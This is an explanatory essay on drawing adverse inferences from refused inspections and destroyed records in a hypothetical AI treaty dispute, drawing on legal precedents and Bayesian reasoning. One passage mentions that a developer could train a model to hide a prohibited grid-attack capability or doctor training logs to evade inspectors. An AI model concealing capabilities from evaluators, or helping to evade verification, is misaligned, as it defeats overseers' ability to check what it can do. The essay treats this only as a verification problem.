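# Adverse inferences from refused access and destroyed records in AI compliance disputes

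## What is an adverse inference, and why would an AI dispute need one?

An adverse inference is a finding that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have been unfavourable to that party. Judges draw such inferences in ordinary civil suits, and governments have asked international tribunals to draw them against other governments. They matter most when one side holds nearly all the evidence, which tends to be the case in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI). A company trains a model on computers that it owns or rents, and it can lock away or delete the files that would show what it did.

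The running example is a hypothetical dispute, because as of October 2026 no international tribunal for limits on AI appears to exist. Several states, including Ruritania, sign a treaty containing an AI red line, which is an agreed prohibition on a specified AI behaviour, capability or use. This red line forbids each party to let anyone on its territory train a model that can plan and carry out an attack on an electricity grid without human direction. The other parties learn from satellite images and electricity data that Zenda, Ruritania's largest developer, ran a data centre close to full load for eleven weeks in the spring. They accuse Ruritania of letting Zenda train a prohibited model. Ruritania replies that Zenda was serving customers and training a harmless successor to its current product.

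The treaty's inspectors ask to test the new model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Ruritania refuses, saying that its defence ministry also uses the model. The inspectors then ask for the checkpoints, the copies of the weights that Zenda saved at intervals during training. Zenda says it overwrote them to free storage.

If Zenda trained the prohibited model, that is the underlying breach, which the inspection was meant to reveal. Turning the inspectors away may also breach the duty to cooperate, whatever the reason. The accusers can easily prove the refusal, since Ruritania admits it. Their difficulty is using the refusal to prove the underlying breach.

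An adverse inference would help the accusers' case but might not be enough to prove it. The tribunal would find that testing the model's weights would have produced evidence against Ruritania. It would then consider that finding with the electricity data and the other evidence before deciding whether the accusers had proved the breach. It might well accept that the tests would have shown some skill at hacking but still doubt that the model reached the treaty's threshold. How much a refusal should count against a party depends on how much more likely a guilty party is to refuse than an innocent one, a calculation covered in the next section.

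### The jewel in *Armory v Delamirie*

The usual starting point is *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh the jewel and took out the stones. The master offered the boy three halfpence, but the boy refused and demanded the jewel back. The apprentice gave him the empty socket, and the boy sued.

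The stones were gone, so nobody could tell the jury what they were worth. Several members of the trade testified to the price of a jewel "of the finest water" (the best quality) that would fit the socket. Chief Justice Pratt directed the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed it to be something less, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best jewels, which they did.

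Persey, in *Desert island judgments*, connects the ruling with spoliation, the destruction, alteration or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep, and with the old maxim that courts presume everything against the spoliator. He finds much the same reasoning in the modern duty of candour, under which English courts expect public authorities to be open when someone challenges a decision. The case is still in use. Regan (2015), in *Strange but true*, lists phone hacking, professional negligence and injury claims among the matters it is relevant to, and an American judge, Lowe, began an opinion by quoting Pratt's direction.

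The case is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests, though, because Pratt's direction concerned only the value of the jewel. The goldsmith was liable because the boy had a right to keep what he found and because a master is responsible for his apprentice's acts, and neither point depended on the missing stones. Ruritania's accusers want to use missing evidence to help establish the violation itself, which goes well beyond Pratt's direction.

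Because the socket had survived, the jury could presume the finest stone that would fit it, but no larger one. The closest equivalent in the Zenda dispute is the record of computing power. A known number of chips can do only so much training in eleven weeks, and a tribunal that inferred a model too large to train on those chips in that time would be guessing.

### Presumptions, burdens of proof and penalties

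Lawyers and diplomats often confuse adverse inferences with similar devices, such as presumptions. A tribunal *may* draw an adverse inference, but it *must* apply a presumption, which treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it. Pratt gave his jury a presumption, since he told them what to conclude unless the goldsmith produced the jewel. Ruritania's tribunal would have no discretion either if the AI treaty provided that any party refusing inspection for sixty days counts as having trained the prohibited model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, raises this possibility in a footnote. It says a regime could presume a substantive violation from a refusal to cooperate, as it says nuclear non-proliferation does, and could also define the refusal as a procedural violation.

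The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. An adverse inference does not shift that burden. The accusers must still prove their case, but the inference counts as evidence for them. If the burden did shift, Ruritania would lose unless it proved that Zenda trained no such model, and it might be unable to do so even if it were innocent. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can show it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, whereas showing that it lacks one can take a great deal of evidence of various kinds. Ruritania would have to do this without the checkpoints, which held some of the evidence that would have helped it.

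Finally, a penalty for non-cooperation punishes conduct and implies nothing about what the evidence contained. Ruritania would owe a fine for refusing inspectors whether or not the weights were incriminating. If it gave inspectors access to the weights a year later and the model turned out to be harmless, the fine could stand, but the adverse inference would have to be withdrawn.

In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), the World Trade Organization's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, treated the duty to supply information and the power to draw inferences as separate questions. Brazil had complained that Canada was subsidising its regional aircraft industry, and the panel hearing the case asked Canada for details of the financing that its export credit agency had given one buyer. Canada refused. The Appellate Body held that governments must answer such requests, because otherwise any of them could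 thwart a panel's fact-finding at will. They must answer even before the complainant has made a prima facie case, one strong enough to win if the other side offers no effective reply.

Although Canada had a duty to answer, the panel had declined to infer from its silence what the papers would have shown, chiefly because Brazil had not tried to show that the buyer got its loan on below-market terms. The Appellate Body upheld the panel on this, according to a Canadian government summary, *Dispute Settlement*.

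### What inspectors would ask for, and who holds it

Baker and colleagues propose that organisations that own or use large computing clusters, mostly AI companies and the cloud providers that rent computers to them, declare in confidence their model weights, training code, training and usage data, intermediate results of computations and hardware use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues describe on-site inspections in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). At a data centre, inspectors would match the identifiers on chips against a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and examine records of large training runs. At the developer's offices, they would review code and interview key staff.

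| Evidence | What it could show about Zenda | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Whether the finished model has the prohibited capability | The developer |
| Checkpoints | Whether an earlier version had it | The developer |
| Training log: code, data, settings, computing use, results over time | What Zenda was trying to build, and how | The developer |
| Output log: users' requests and the model's answers | Whether anyone used the model to plan an attack | The developer, or a customer running its own copy |
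| Computing records: chip inventories, activity logs, power use | How much computation took place, and when | The data centre's owner, and partly the electricity supplier |
| Staff interviews | Purposes, side projects, reasons for deletions | Employees, within reach of the developer and the state |

These items are not interchangeable. Zenda could have trained a model to attack grids and then trained the ability away, or trained the model to hide it, before anyone tested the final weights. A checkpoint from the middle of the run or a training log might reveal the earlier state, but the log is the developer's own account, and Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways of evading an inspection. Inspectors can use checkpoints to test the log by restarting training from one, following the declared procedure for a stretch and seeing whether they arrive at the next. When Zenda overwrote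 its checkpoints, it therefore also weakened its surviving log as evidence in its favour.

Outsiders can learn some things without permission. Wasil and colleagues describe satellite and infrared imaging, customs data, financial intelligence, whistleblowers and energy monitoring, and they think that an accurate figure for a data centre's energy use would give a reasonable estimate of the computation it performed. That is enough to establish that Zenda's machines were busy, but not what they were computing, and the eleven weeks of electricity use fit Ruritania's account as well as they fit the accusation. Wasil and colleagues also concede that such methods are weak against software-level violations. Harack and colleagues go further and conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation.

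The practical reason to allow adverse inferences is that almost all the evidence that could distinguish a prohibited training run from a permitted one, apart from a whistleblower's account, requires the consent of Zenda or Ruritania. If a tribunal could never count a refusal against the party refusing, a guilty state would do best to refuse every time.

The accused does not always hold all the evidence. If Zenda had rented its chips from a cloud company in another treaty state, that company could hand over records of how heavily Zenda used them. An engineer who has left the country can also provide evidence. There are also two accused parties here, since Ruritania withheld the weights while Zenda overwrote the checkpoints. An adverse inference counts against whoever is responsible for the absence of the evidence, so the accusers would have to show why a company's deletion should count against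 a government. Baker and colleagues face a similar problem in deciding whether a government is behind a company's violation. They suggest reporting duties, under which a government that could reasonably have spotted the violation and failed to report it may be complicit. A duty on states to make their developers keep checkpoints would similarly make a government answerable for lost records. Without one, the accusers' argument about the checkpoints is much weaker than their argument about the weights.

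### Who would judge

The need for an inference depends on which body decides the case. A treaty inspectorate would have technical staff and perhaps a continuous presence on site, but it could not force its way in. It also might not have to decide whether a breach occurred. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, mainly refers apparent non-compliance to states, chiefly by reporting to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate on that model could report that it was unable to verify Zenda's training run and go no further. It could also respond in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the computing cluster.

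An international court has no such middle course once it has a case to decide. It must find for one side or the other, usually on documents that the parties choose to file, and it has no police to search a data centre. It would also be judging only Ruritania, because Zenda is a company and not a party to the treaty. Of the bodies that might hear the dispute, it has the fewest ways to deal with a refusal besides drawing an adverse inference.

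A regulator deals directly with the developer. It can usually demand documents under statute and fine a company for withholding them. If it licenses models, it can also make inspection a condition of the licence. Zenda would then lose its licence for refusing inspection, and nobody would need to infer anything about the spring. But Zenda's regulator belongs to Ruritania, the accused state. A domestic court can order a party to produce files or stop deleting them, and can punish disobedience, so it has remedies to try before resorting to inference. However, its orders have little force abroad, and a claim of military secrecy may defeat them at home.

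### Refused access and destroyed records

Ruritania's refusal and Zenda's overwriting both leave the tribunal without evidence, but Ruritania's weights still exist. Ruritania can change its mind, and the tribunal can make that easier by narrowing the request, setting a deadline or proposing managed access. Managed access is inspection under limits that protect secrets, such as supervised queries instead of copies of the weights. Baker and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agreed test runs on secured hardware and releases only a small result, perhaps a pass or a fail. States have real secrets to protect, so a tribunal should be slow to infer much from one refusal of a broad demand. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for also refusing a test that reveals almost nothing. An inference from refused access can also be corrected if the weights later become available and show that it was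 wrong.

That holds only while the evidence is unchanged. If Zenda keeps training the model during the stand-off and saves no copy of the version that inspectors asked for, the refusal becomes a loss of evidence that later access will not repair.

Negotiating safeguards cannot bring back the overwritten checkpoints, and quite possibly nobody will ever find out what they contained. The tribunal can examine only who overwrote the files, when, under what rule, and whether that person knew that inspectors wanted them. If Zenda overwrote its checkpoints in May under a rule that it applied to every project, and the inspectors first wrote in July, the loss may be routine deletion. If Zenda overwrote them the day after the letter arrived, it needs a convincing explanation.

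Pratt's direction fits the weights much better than the checkpoints. It let the goldsmith avoid the presumption by producing the jewel, but the law report does not record whether he still had the stones. If he had sold them, or his apprentice had lost them, he could not have avoided the presumption, even if they were worth no more than three halfpence.

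## How much does a refusal or a missing record prove?

If all states turned inspectors away, whether guilty or innocent, the tribunal could learn nothing about Zenda's training run from Ruritania's refusal. If guilty states refuse more often than innocent ones, the tribunal can work out how much the refusal proves with Bayes' rule, a theorem for calculating how much new evidence should change a probability.

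The rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule in this form: the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. For a refusal, with P standing for probability, that means:

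odds of breach after refusal = odds of breach before × P(refuse if guilty) / P(refuse if innocent)

Suppose the tribunal starts with a 20% probability that Zenda trained the prohibited model, and guilty states refuse inspection 90% of the time. These numbers, like all others about Ruritania in this section, are invented. Out of 100 accused states like Ruritania, 20 would be guilty, and 18 of those would refuse. If innocent states refuse 30% of the time, 24 of the 80 innocent states would also refuse. Then 18 of the 42 refusing states would be guilty, so a refusal raises the probability of a breach from 20% to 43%. If innocent states refuse only 5% of the time, 18 of the 22 refusing states would be guilty, and the probability rises to 82%.

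The likelihood ratio is 3 in the first case and 18 in the second, although Ruritania has done exactly the same thing in both. A refusal to hand over a full copy of the weights is probably closer to the first case, and a refusal of managed access closer to the second. The starting probability matters too:

| Probability of breach before the refusal | Afterwards, if innocent states refuse 30% of the time | Afterwards, if innocent states refuse 5% of the time |
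|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 49% |
| 20% | 43% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

If innocent states refuse only 5% of the time, the probability that a state that refuses is guilty is near 95% only if guilt and innocence were equally likely before the refusal. Inferring 95% from the refusal rate alone is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of a refusal given innocence with the probability of innocence given a refusal.

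If the probability of a breach starts at 20%, a refusal alone could raise it to 95% only if states in breach were at least 76 times as likely to refuse as innocent states (a likelihood ratio of 76). If states in breach refuse 90% of the time, innocent states would have to refuse no more than about 1.2% of the time. To make a breach more likely than not, the ratio must exceed 4, so innocent states would have to refuse less than 22.5% of the time.

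By the same reasoning, cooperating would count in Ruritania's favor. If innocent states refuse 30% of the time, 58 of the 100 states would admit inspectors, and only two would be guilty. Agreeing to the inspection would therefore lower the probability of a breach from 20% to about 3% before anyone tested the model.

For Zenda's overwritten checkpoints, the tribunal would compare how often guilty and innocent developers overwrite theirs. If 90% of guilty developers do so and 80% of innocent ones do too, to save storage, the loss raises the probability of guilt only from 20% to 22%. An unusual loss isn't necessarily strong evidence either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Triggs and Buckleton in which a prosecutor points out that a child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do this. If 3% of abused children also rock, the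 rocking is no evidence of abuse. Similarly, a rare storage fault that wipes a training log is no evidence of guilt if it is equally likely to affect guilty and innocent developers.

### Where the rates would come from

Nobody has counted how often innocent states refuse AI inspections. Even with a count, the tribunal would have to decide which states to compare with Ruritania. Innocent states in general might refuse 5% of the time, while those whose defence ministries use the model in question might refuse 60% of the time. If the tribunal uses the 60% figure, Ruritania's refusal raises the probability of a breach only to 27%.

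Statisticians call this the reference class problem. It arose in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with heroin in his digestive tract. To estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, the prosecution used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport. But Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would have been very different. Toll collectors are easy to rule out as irrelevant, but it is harder to choose between all innocent states and innocent states with military secrets, since both are plausible comparison groups. Past rates may also mislead once states know the consequences of refusing.

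A tribunal can still work with a range of estimates. In *State v. Boyd*, a Minnesota paternity case, the genetic match was so rare that any starting probability of fatherhood above about 0.8% gave a final probability above 90%, so the court did not need to choose one. Ruritania's refusal is much weaker evidence. If innocent states refuse between 5% and 30% of the time, the probability of a breach is between 43% and 82%, so the tribunal cannot tell whether a breach is more likely than not.

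### Adding other evidence

Suppose customs records now show that Zenda imported the controllers that run electricity substations. A developer training the prohibited model would buy them 60% of the time and an innocent developer 10% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 6. The purchase alone raises the probability of a breach from 20% to 60%. Combined with the weaker refusal, it gives a ratio of 3 × 6 = 18 and a probability of 82%, the same as the stronger refusal alone. If innocent states refuse only 5% of the time, the purchase and the refusal together give 96%. The accusers could then show that a breach was more likely than not anywhere in the range.

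The tribunal may multiply the ratios only if the two items are independent given guilt and also given innocence. If it assumes that Ruritania is innocent, learning of the controllers must not change how likely a refusal is, and the same must hold if it assumes guilt.

This could easily fail. Suppose that innocent developers buy the controllers only for secret government work on protecting the grid, and that states with such projects refuse inspectors 90% of the time. Innocent states could still refuse 30% of the time overall, so the ratio for each item taken separately would not change. But 9% of innocent states would now both buy controllers and refuse, instead of 3%. Among guilty states the figure is 54%, so the ratio for the pair is 6, and the probability stays at 60%. The refusal adds nothing because an innocent state that had bought the controllers would very likely have refused too.

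Sally Clark's conviction for murdering her two baby sons shows how serious a mistake it can be to treat related events as independent. A paediatrician testified that the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared that figure to get about 1 in 73 million for two. The multiplication was unjustified because genetic or environmental causes can make a second death in the same family more likely. An appeal court later quashed the conviction. The accusers would make a similar mistake if they counted three refusals by Ruritania, all for the same military reason, as three separate items with a combined ratio of 27. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, points out that probability theory doesn't require a court to assess evidence item by item, and that assessing related items together helps to avoid double counting.

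### Should missing evidence change the probability of guilt?

So far this section has treated the refusal as one more item of evidence. But the tribunal would also be deciding without the model's weights, and some theorists think a high probability cannot make up for missing evidence. They distinguish how strongly the evidence favours one side from how much evidence there is. John Maynard Keynes called the second quantity "weight" in 1921. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a claim, he wrote, but it always adds weight. The term can be confusing because the statistician I. J. Good used "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) describes. Good's measure is of how strongly the evidence favours one side, which Keynes distinguished from weight.

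The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example in which the probability is high enough but the weight is not. A rodeo has a thousand spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers sue one spectator and have no other evidence against him. The probability that he got in without paying is 50.1%, yet most people think it would be unjust to hold him liable. A tribunal that calculated an 82% probability against Ruritania might hesitate for the same reason, since nobody had run the test most likely to settle the matter.

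According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, David Kaye and Richard Friedman, who defend the use of probability, would let a court adjust the final probability for missing evidence by drawing an adverse inference. The direction of the adjustment depends on who is responsible for the missing evidence. Kaye would lower the probability of liability when a plaintiff offers only statistics, because such a thin case is suspicious. Ruritania is the accused and has withheld the evidence itself, so the probability would rise in its case.

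Dale Nance, an American evidence scholar, objects that a court knows too little about the missing evidence to quantify the inference, which makes the adjustment arbitrary. He also thinks the inference leaves the problem to the wrong people, since juries usually weigh the evidence in American trials and he wants judges to manage how parties preserve and present it. A judge could order a party to produce an item and, if the party failed to do so, find the disputed fact against that party. This would give parties a reason to keep their records.

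In *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences* (2010), Nance proposes that courts drastically limit juries' use of adverse inferences in evidence-tampering cases. Judges would instead order separate payments or stop the offending party from contesting a particular issue. eDiscovery Law's *adverse inference*, a digest of American rulings, includes a similar antitrust case in which the court declined to impose an adverse inference on the drug company Vyera and instead barred it from calling a former employee in its defence or using documents he had written.

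Nance is partly worried about prejudice. *Informing Juries About Spoliation* (2021) quotes an American court's warning that evidence of destruction makes jurors see those responsible as "scoundrels who deserve defeat". The article also gives the opposing view, that such evidence can support legitimate inferences about liability.

Nance's objection about juries has little force against an international tribunal, where the same judges manage and weigh the evidence. His charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because the rates are guesses. But ignoring the refusal is also a guess, since it sets the likelihood ratio at exactly 1. A stated range at least lets Ruritania dispute the numbers.

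The two approaches differ most over innocent losses. In *Missing Evidence* (1991), Nance counts evidence as suppressed when the only side with reasonable access to it does not present it, even if nobody meant to hide it. Zenda's checkpoints could qualify even if it overwrote them just to save storage. A judge following Nance might then act against Zenda to encourage better record-keeping, although the loss had raised the probability of a breach by only two percentage points. That may be good policy, but it would penalize Zenda for poor record-keeping.

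Lazic suggests accounting for missing evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, with lower powers for less complete evidence. A ratio of 18 raised to the power 0.5 becomes about 4.2, and the probability of a breach falls from 82% to 51%. Lazic concedes that choosing the power may be hard. A worse problem arises when the accused caused the gap, because the discount weakens incriminating evidence. Ruritania would benefit from withholding the weights unless the tribunal gave the refusal its full ratio and applied the discount only to other evidence.

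*Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) reports that Di Bello would instead make completeness a separate condition for conviction, alongside high probability. This seems the better way to treat a gap that nobody caused. But if the condition had no exceptions, a guilty state could avoid any finding by withholding enough evidence. When the accused is responsible for the gap, a tribunal does better to count the refusal as evidence, according to its likelihood ratio, and keep asking for the model's weights, since a single test could still overturn an 82% probability.

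### Matching the inference to the missing item

An adverse inference can prove no more than the missing item itself could have proved. If a man accused of robbing a bank refuses to give a handwriting sample, his refusal is some evidence that he wrote the note the cashier received, but it is hardly evidence that he shot and killed a guard.

American courts also allow a looser inference from "consciousness of guilt". The legal text *§ 9.07 Adverse Inferences* gives examples including escape, false statements, attempts to bribe witnesses and refusing a handwriting sample, and warns that such conduct is often ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear what the person feels guilty about. Zenda might have overwritten its checkpoints to hide that it had trained the model on pirated books. A tribunal that treated concealment as evidence of guilt in general could then hold Ruritania responsible for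 a grid-attack model because Zenda had hidden a copyright infringement.

In *Doubleline v. Odebrecht* (2021), which eDiscovery Law summarises, investors accused a construction group of deliberately destroying the encryption keys to a secret accounting system that tracked bribes. The court let the jury consider evidence about the destruction. The accounts would have recorded payments, so their loss is directly relevant to whether the company paid bribes and how much. It is far less relevant to whether investors relied on the company's public statements when they bought its bonds.

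Forensic scientists similarly distinguish the source of a trace from the crime itself. A DNA match may show whose blood is on the floor without showing who committed the murder. Zenda's weights could show what the finished model can do, but they are poor evidence of why Zenda built it or whether Ruritania's government knew. The missing weights therefore support an inference about capability, but the accusers need other evidence about Zenda's purpose and the government's knowledge.

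Even an inference about capability may not prove a breach. Suppose the tribunal is 80% sure that testing would have shown serious hacking skill, and 60% sure that a model with such skill would reach the treaty's threshold. If no model could reach the threshold without that skill, the probability that Zenda's model reached it is 48%, so the accusers have not shown even that a breach is more likely than not.

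## What did the International Court of Justice infer in the Corfu Channel case?

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the Corfu Channel, the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944, checked it in 1945 and found no mines, so somebody had laid a new minefield in peacetime.

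The UN Security Council recommended that Britain and Albania take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for legal disputes between states. Britain had no direct proof of who laid the mines or that Albania knew about them. According to the court's judgment in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Britain barely argued its first allegation, that Albania had laid the mines. Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats.

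Britain tried harder to show that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer named Karel Kovacic, said he had seen mines loaded onto the ships a few days before the explosions. The Court held that such a grave charge against a state required more certainty than this evidence provided. Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

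### What control of territory allowed

The Court first explained that the presence of mines in waters Albania controlled did not by itself show that Albania knew or ought to have known of them. It also did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof. Britain could still ask for an explanation, and Albania could not avoid giving one just by saying that it knew nothing.

Control did affect the kind of evidence Britain could use. A state's exclusive control of its territory can prevent a victim from obtaining direct proof, so the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The Court said such evidence has special weight when it consists of linked facts "leading logically to a single conclusion". But the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

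Albania did suffer for failing to explain its own conduct, but if the burden of proof had shifted to it, the Court would have had little reason to send naval experts to test what a lookout could see from the Albanian coast. A law-journal comment from the time, *Corfu Channel Case*, suggested instead that the Court's distinction between types of evidence had shifted the burden in practice.

The Court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by collecting evidence itself. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers had entered Albanian waters against Albania's wishes and cut 22 mines from their moorings. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before the minelayers or the Albanians removed it. The Court rejected this argument because a right to intervene for evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states. This ruling is a good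 reason to accept inferences, though the Court did not offer it as one, because a victim that may not go in and collect the evidence has few alternatives.

### How the Court inferred knowledge

The Court inferred that Albania knew about the minelaying from how it had behaved and what its lookouts could have seen. Albania had watched the strait closely since at least May 1946, when one of its batteries fired towards two British cruisers, and it demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass. Both sides agreed that the mines were new, so someone must have laid them while Albania was watching, which made its claim of ignorance improbable.

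Albania's behaviour after the explosions also counted against it. In two telegrams to the United Nations in November, it protested about the British ships but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It did not notify shipping of the minefield or open an investigation, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission of inquiry. The Court thought this conduct would make sense if Albania had known about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

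The Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area, and the Court found that they must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts sent a small, blacked-out motor ship past St George's Monastery, where Albania kept a lookout post. Observers there saw and heard it. The experts concluded that lookouts at the monastery, Cape Kiephali and Denta Point must have noticed the minelaying if the weather was normal.

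Nobody had proved that there was a lookout post at Denta Point, so the Court relied on a narrower finding, that lookouts at one or both of the other posts would have seen the minelayers, whichever direction they came from. It concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible because it had failed to warn ships of the mines, not merely because it knew about them. Even if the mines had been laid on the last possible night, Albania had time to give a warning, since its lookouts reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion.

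The Court relied on circumstantial evidence, much of which Britain and the experts had gathered. It did not find that Albania had withheld or destroyed any particular evidence, so its inference was not an adverse inference in the strict sense. The Court came closest to one when it treated Albania's failure to investigate as a sign that Albania had something to hide.

### The dissenting judges' objections

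The two sets of facts depended on each other more than the Court's account suggests. The experts' tests showed what a lookout would have seen, so they were evidence of Albania's knowledge only if someone was at the post and paying attention. Bohuslav Ečer, whom Albania had chosen to sit on the case because it had no national among the judges, pointed out in *Dissenting Opinion by Dr. Ecer* (Ecer, 1949) that the experts' conclusion assumed a post at Denta Point and normal weather. Britain had proved neither, and even the date of the minelaying was unknown.

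He also offered innocent explanations for Albania's behaviour. He said Albania first learned of the minefield from a British note of 9 December, which would explain why it had not protested about mines in November. An international board in London was responsible for announcing newly discovered minefields. If Albania had known of the mines, it could have removed them in the three weeks before the British sweep. In his view, an inference is sound only if it is the only rational conclusion, and if two are possible, a court must choose the one that favours the accused.

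Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov*, went further and doubted that a court could hold a state responsible on indirect evidence of this kind, writing that "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities." He also thought it unfair to infer guilt from clumsy diplomatic letters sent by a new government with no experience of international affairs. Judge Zoričić agreed about Albania's inexperience. He added that the lookouts at the two proven posts could only have seen ships pass, and that nobody had shown they should have realised the ships were going to lay mines.

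Krylov's general objection goes too far, because if courts refused indirect evidence, a state could escape responsibility for almost anything it did out of sight. Azevedo (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Azevedo*, accepted such evidence, noting that a court may even impose a death sentence based on it, but still found Albania's knowledge unproved. He also rejected Ečer's point about removing the mines, since Britain was watching and lifting them would have been much harder than laying them. He would have held Albania responsible for negligence, because it ought to have posted lookouts where they could detect minelaying. This approach avoids the weakest step in the Court's reasoning, the inference from what lookouts could have seen to what the government knew.

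### The orders Britain would not produce

Britain withheld evidence from the Court in the same case. Albania claimed that the October voyage violated its sovereignty because it was not innocent passage, which means passage through a state's waters that does not threaten that state. After the shooting in May, Britain had warned that its ships would return fire in future. In September the Admiralty, which ran the navy, told its Mediterranean commander that ministers wished to know whether the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves".

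A report by the *Volage*'s commander mentioned orders called XCU in a passage about studying Albania's coastal defences. The Court asked Britain to produce the orders, but Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The Court said it could not draw from the refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise".

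The judges looked instead at what the ships had done. The squadron sailed in line with its main guns in their normal position, and it did not open fire even after two ships struck mines. The Court accepted that Britain had meant to test Albania's attitude and to show enough force to deter another attack, but considered this lawful. It held, by fourteen votes to two, that the voyage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

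Krylov also declined to guess what the orders contained. He used the same kind of evidence as the majority to judge the voyage but reached the opposite result, because he thought the four warships were there to intimidate. Ecer was more willing to infer something from the refusal. If Britain had only wanted to avoid another shooting, he asked, "why conceal it?" But he held that a single suspicious fact could not overcome the presumption that states act lawfully. In the terms of the previous section, he started with a low probability that the voyage was unlawful, and the refusal was too weak as evidence to raise it much.

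### What the orders said

Britain later released the orders to its National Archives, and Carty (2004) printed them in *The Corfu Channel Case*, along with the government's correspondence about whether to disclose them. Rear-Admiral Kinahan, who commanded the squadron, wrote that "it has been decided to test the Albanian reactions" to Britain's diplomatic notes. He forbade any action against Albanian forces unless they committed a hostile act first.

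He had also prepared for a fight. Lookouts were to watch every likely Albanian gun position constantly. He listed five possible targets from air photographs and arranged for an aircraft carrier to stand by with planes to direct the ships' fire. If the Albanians fired, he hoped to complete "retaliatory action" within an hour.

British officials had argued for about three months over whether to produce these papers. Sir Hartley Shawcross, the Attorney General, first favoured disclosure because a refusal might look even more sinister than the orders. He later warned that producing them would probably cost Britain its damages. The Lord Chancellor, the government's senior law officer in the House of Lords, argued that honesty required Britain to give them to the Court. The Admiralty wanted the Court to judge the ships by their actions, and in January 1949 Prime Minister Clement Attlee sided with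 it.

The orders contained some real secrets, such as radio frequencies and the name of an intelligence handbook. But the Court had asked for the orders for its own use, and the Admiralty privately conceded that its security objections were not strong enough to justify refusing to show them to the Court alone. The Foreign Office's legal adviser, Sir Eric Beckett, considered submitting a censored copy with enlarged blanks to make the small secret passages look longer. Carty concludes that the officials' main worry was losing the case.

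An inference that the orders would have hurt Britain's case would therefore have been correct, at least in the view of Britain's own lawyers. More specific inferences would have had mixed results:

| Possible inference from the refusal | What the orders show |
|---|---|
| Britain planned an unprovoked attack | False: the ships could act only after a hostile act |
| Britain wanted to test Albania | True, but the Court already knew this and thought it lawful |
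| The ships had orders to observe coastal defences | Largely true: lookouts had to watch the likely gun positions |
| Britain planned more than brief return fire | Probably true: it prepared for up to an hour of retaliation |

The orders to watch the guns matter because Beckett told the Court that nothing in XCU ordered the ships to reconnoitre the defences. Carty thinks Beckett misled the Court about what the orders probably contained, though one could argue that the lookouts were there to protect the ships. If the judges had read the orders, they might still have found the passage innocent, since the squadron never fired. But they would have had to decide whether an hour's bombardment would have been self-defence or punishment.

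The Court had a reasonable argument for looking at events first, because it knew how the ships had behaved. But it could have inferred that the orders contained something unfavourable without finding the voyage unlawful. By giving the refusal no separate weight, it let Britain withhold the orders without consequence. Beckett noted in his final report that the judges had not even criticised the refusal. The Court faced a similar choice nearly sixty years later over Serbia's blacked-out minutes in the Bosnian genocide case.

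### Is a data centre like territorial waters?

The Court's reason for accepting inferences applies well to the hypothetical dispute over Zenda, where the accusers find it at least as hard as Britain did to get direct proof. Zenda's control is tighter than Albania's in one respect, because strangers can sail through a strait but usually need an account or password to use a developer's chips.

However, Zenda's position differs from Albania's if it owns the data centre and runs its own training there. Albania was accused of knowing about mines that someone else had laid in its waters. A developer that starts an eleven-week training run is more like the minelayer, and it almost certainly knows about the run. A cloud company that rents chips to Zenda is closer to Albania's position, because it controls the building but its customer decides what to compute.

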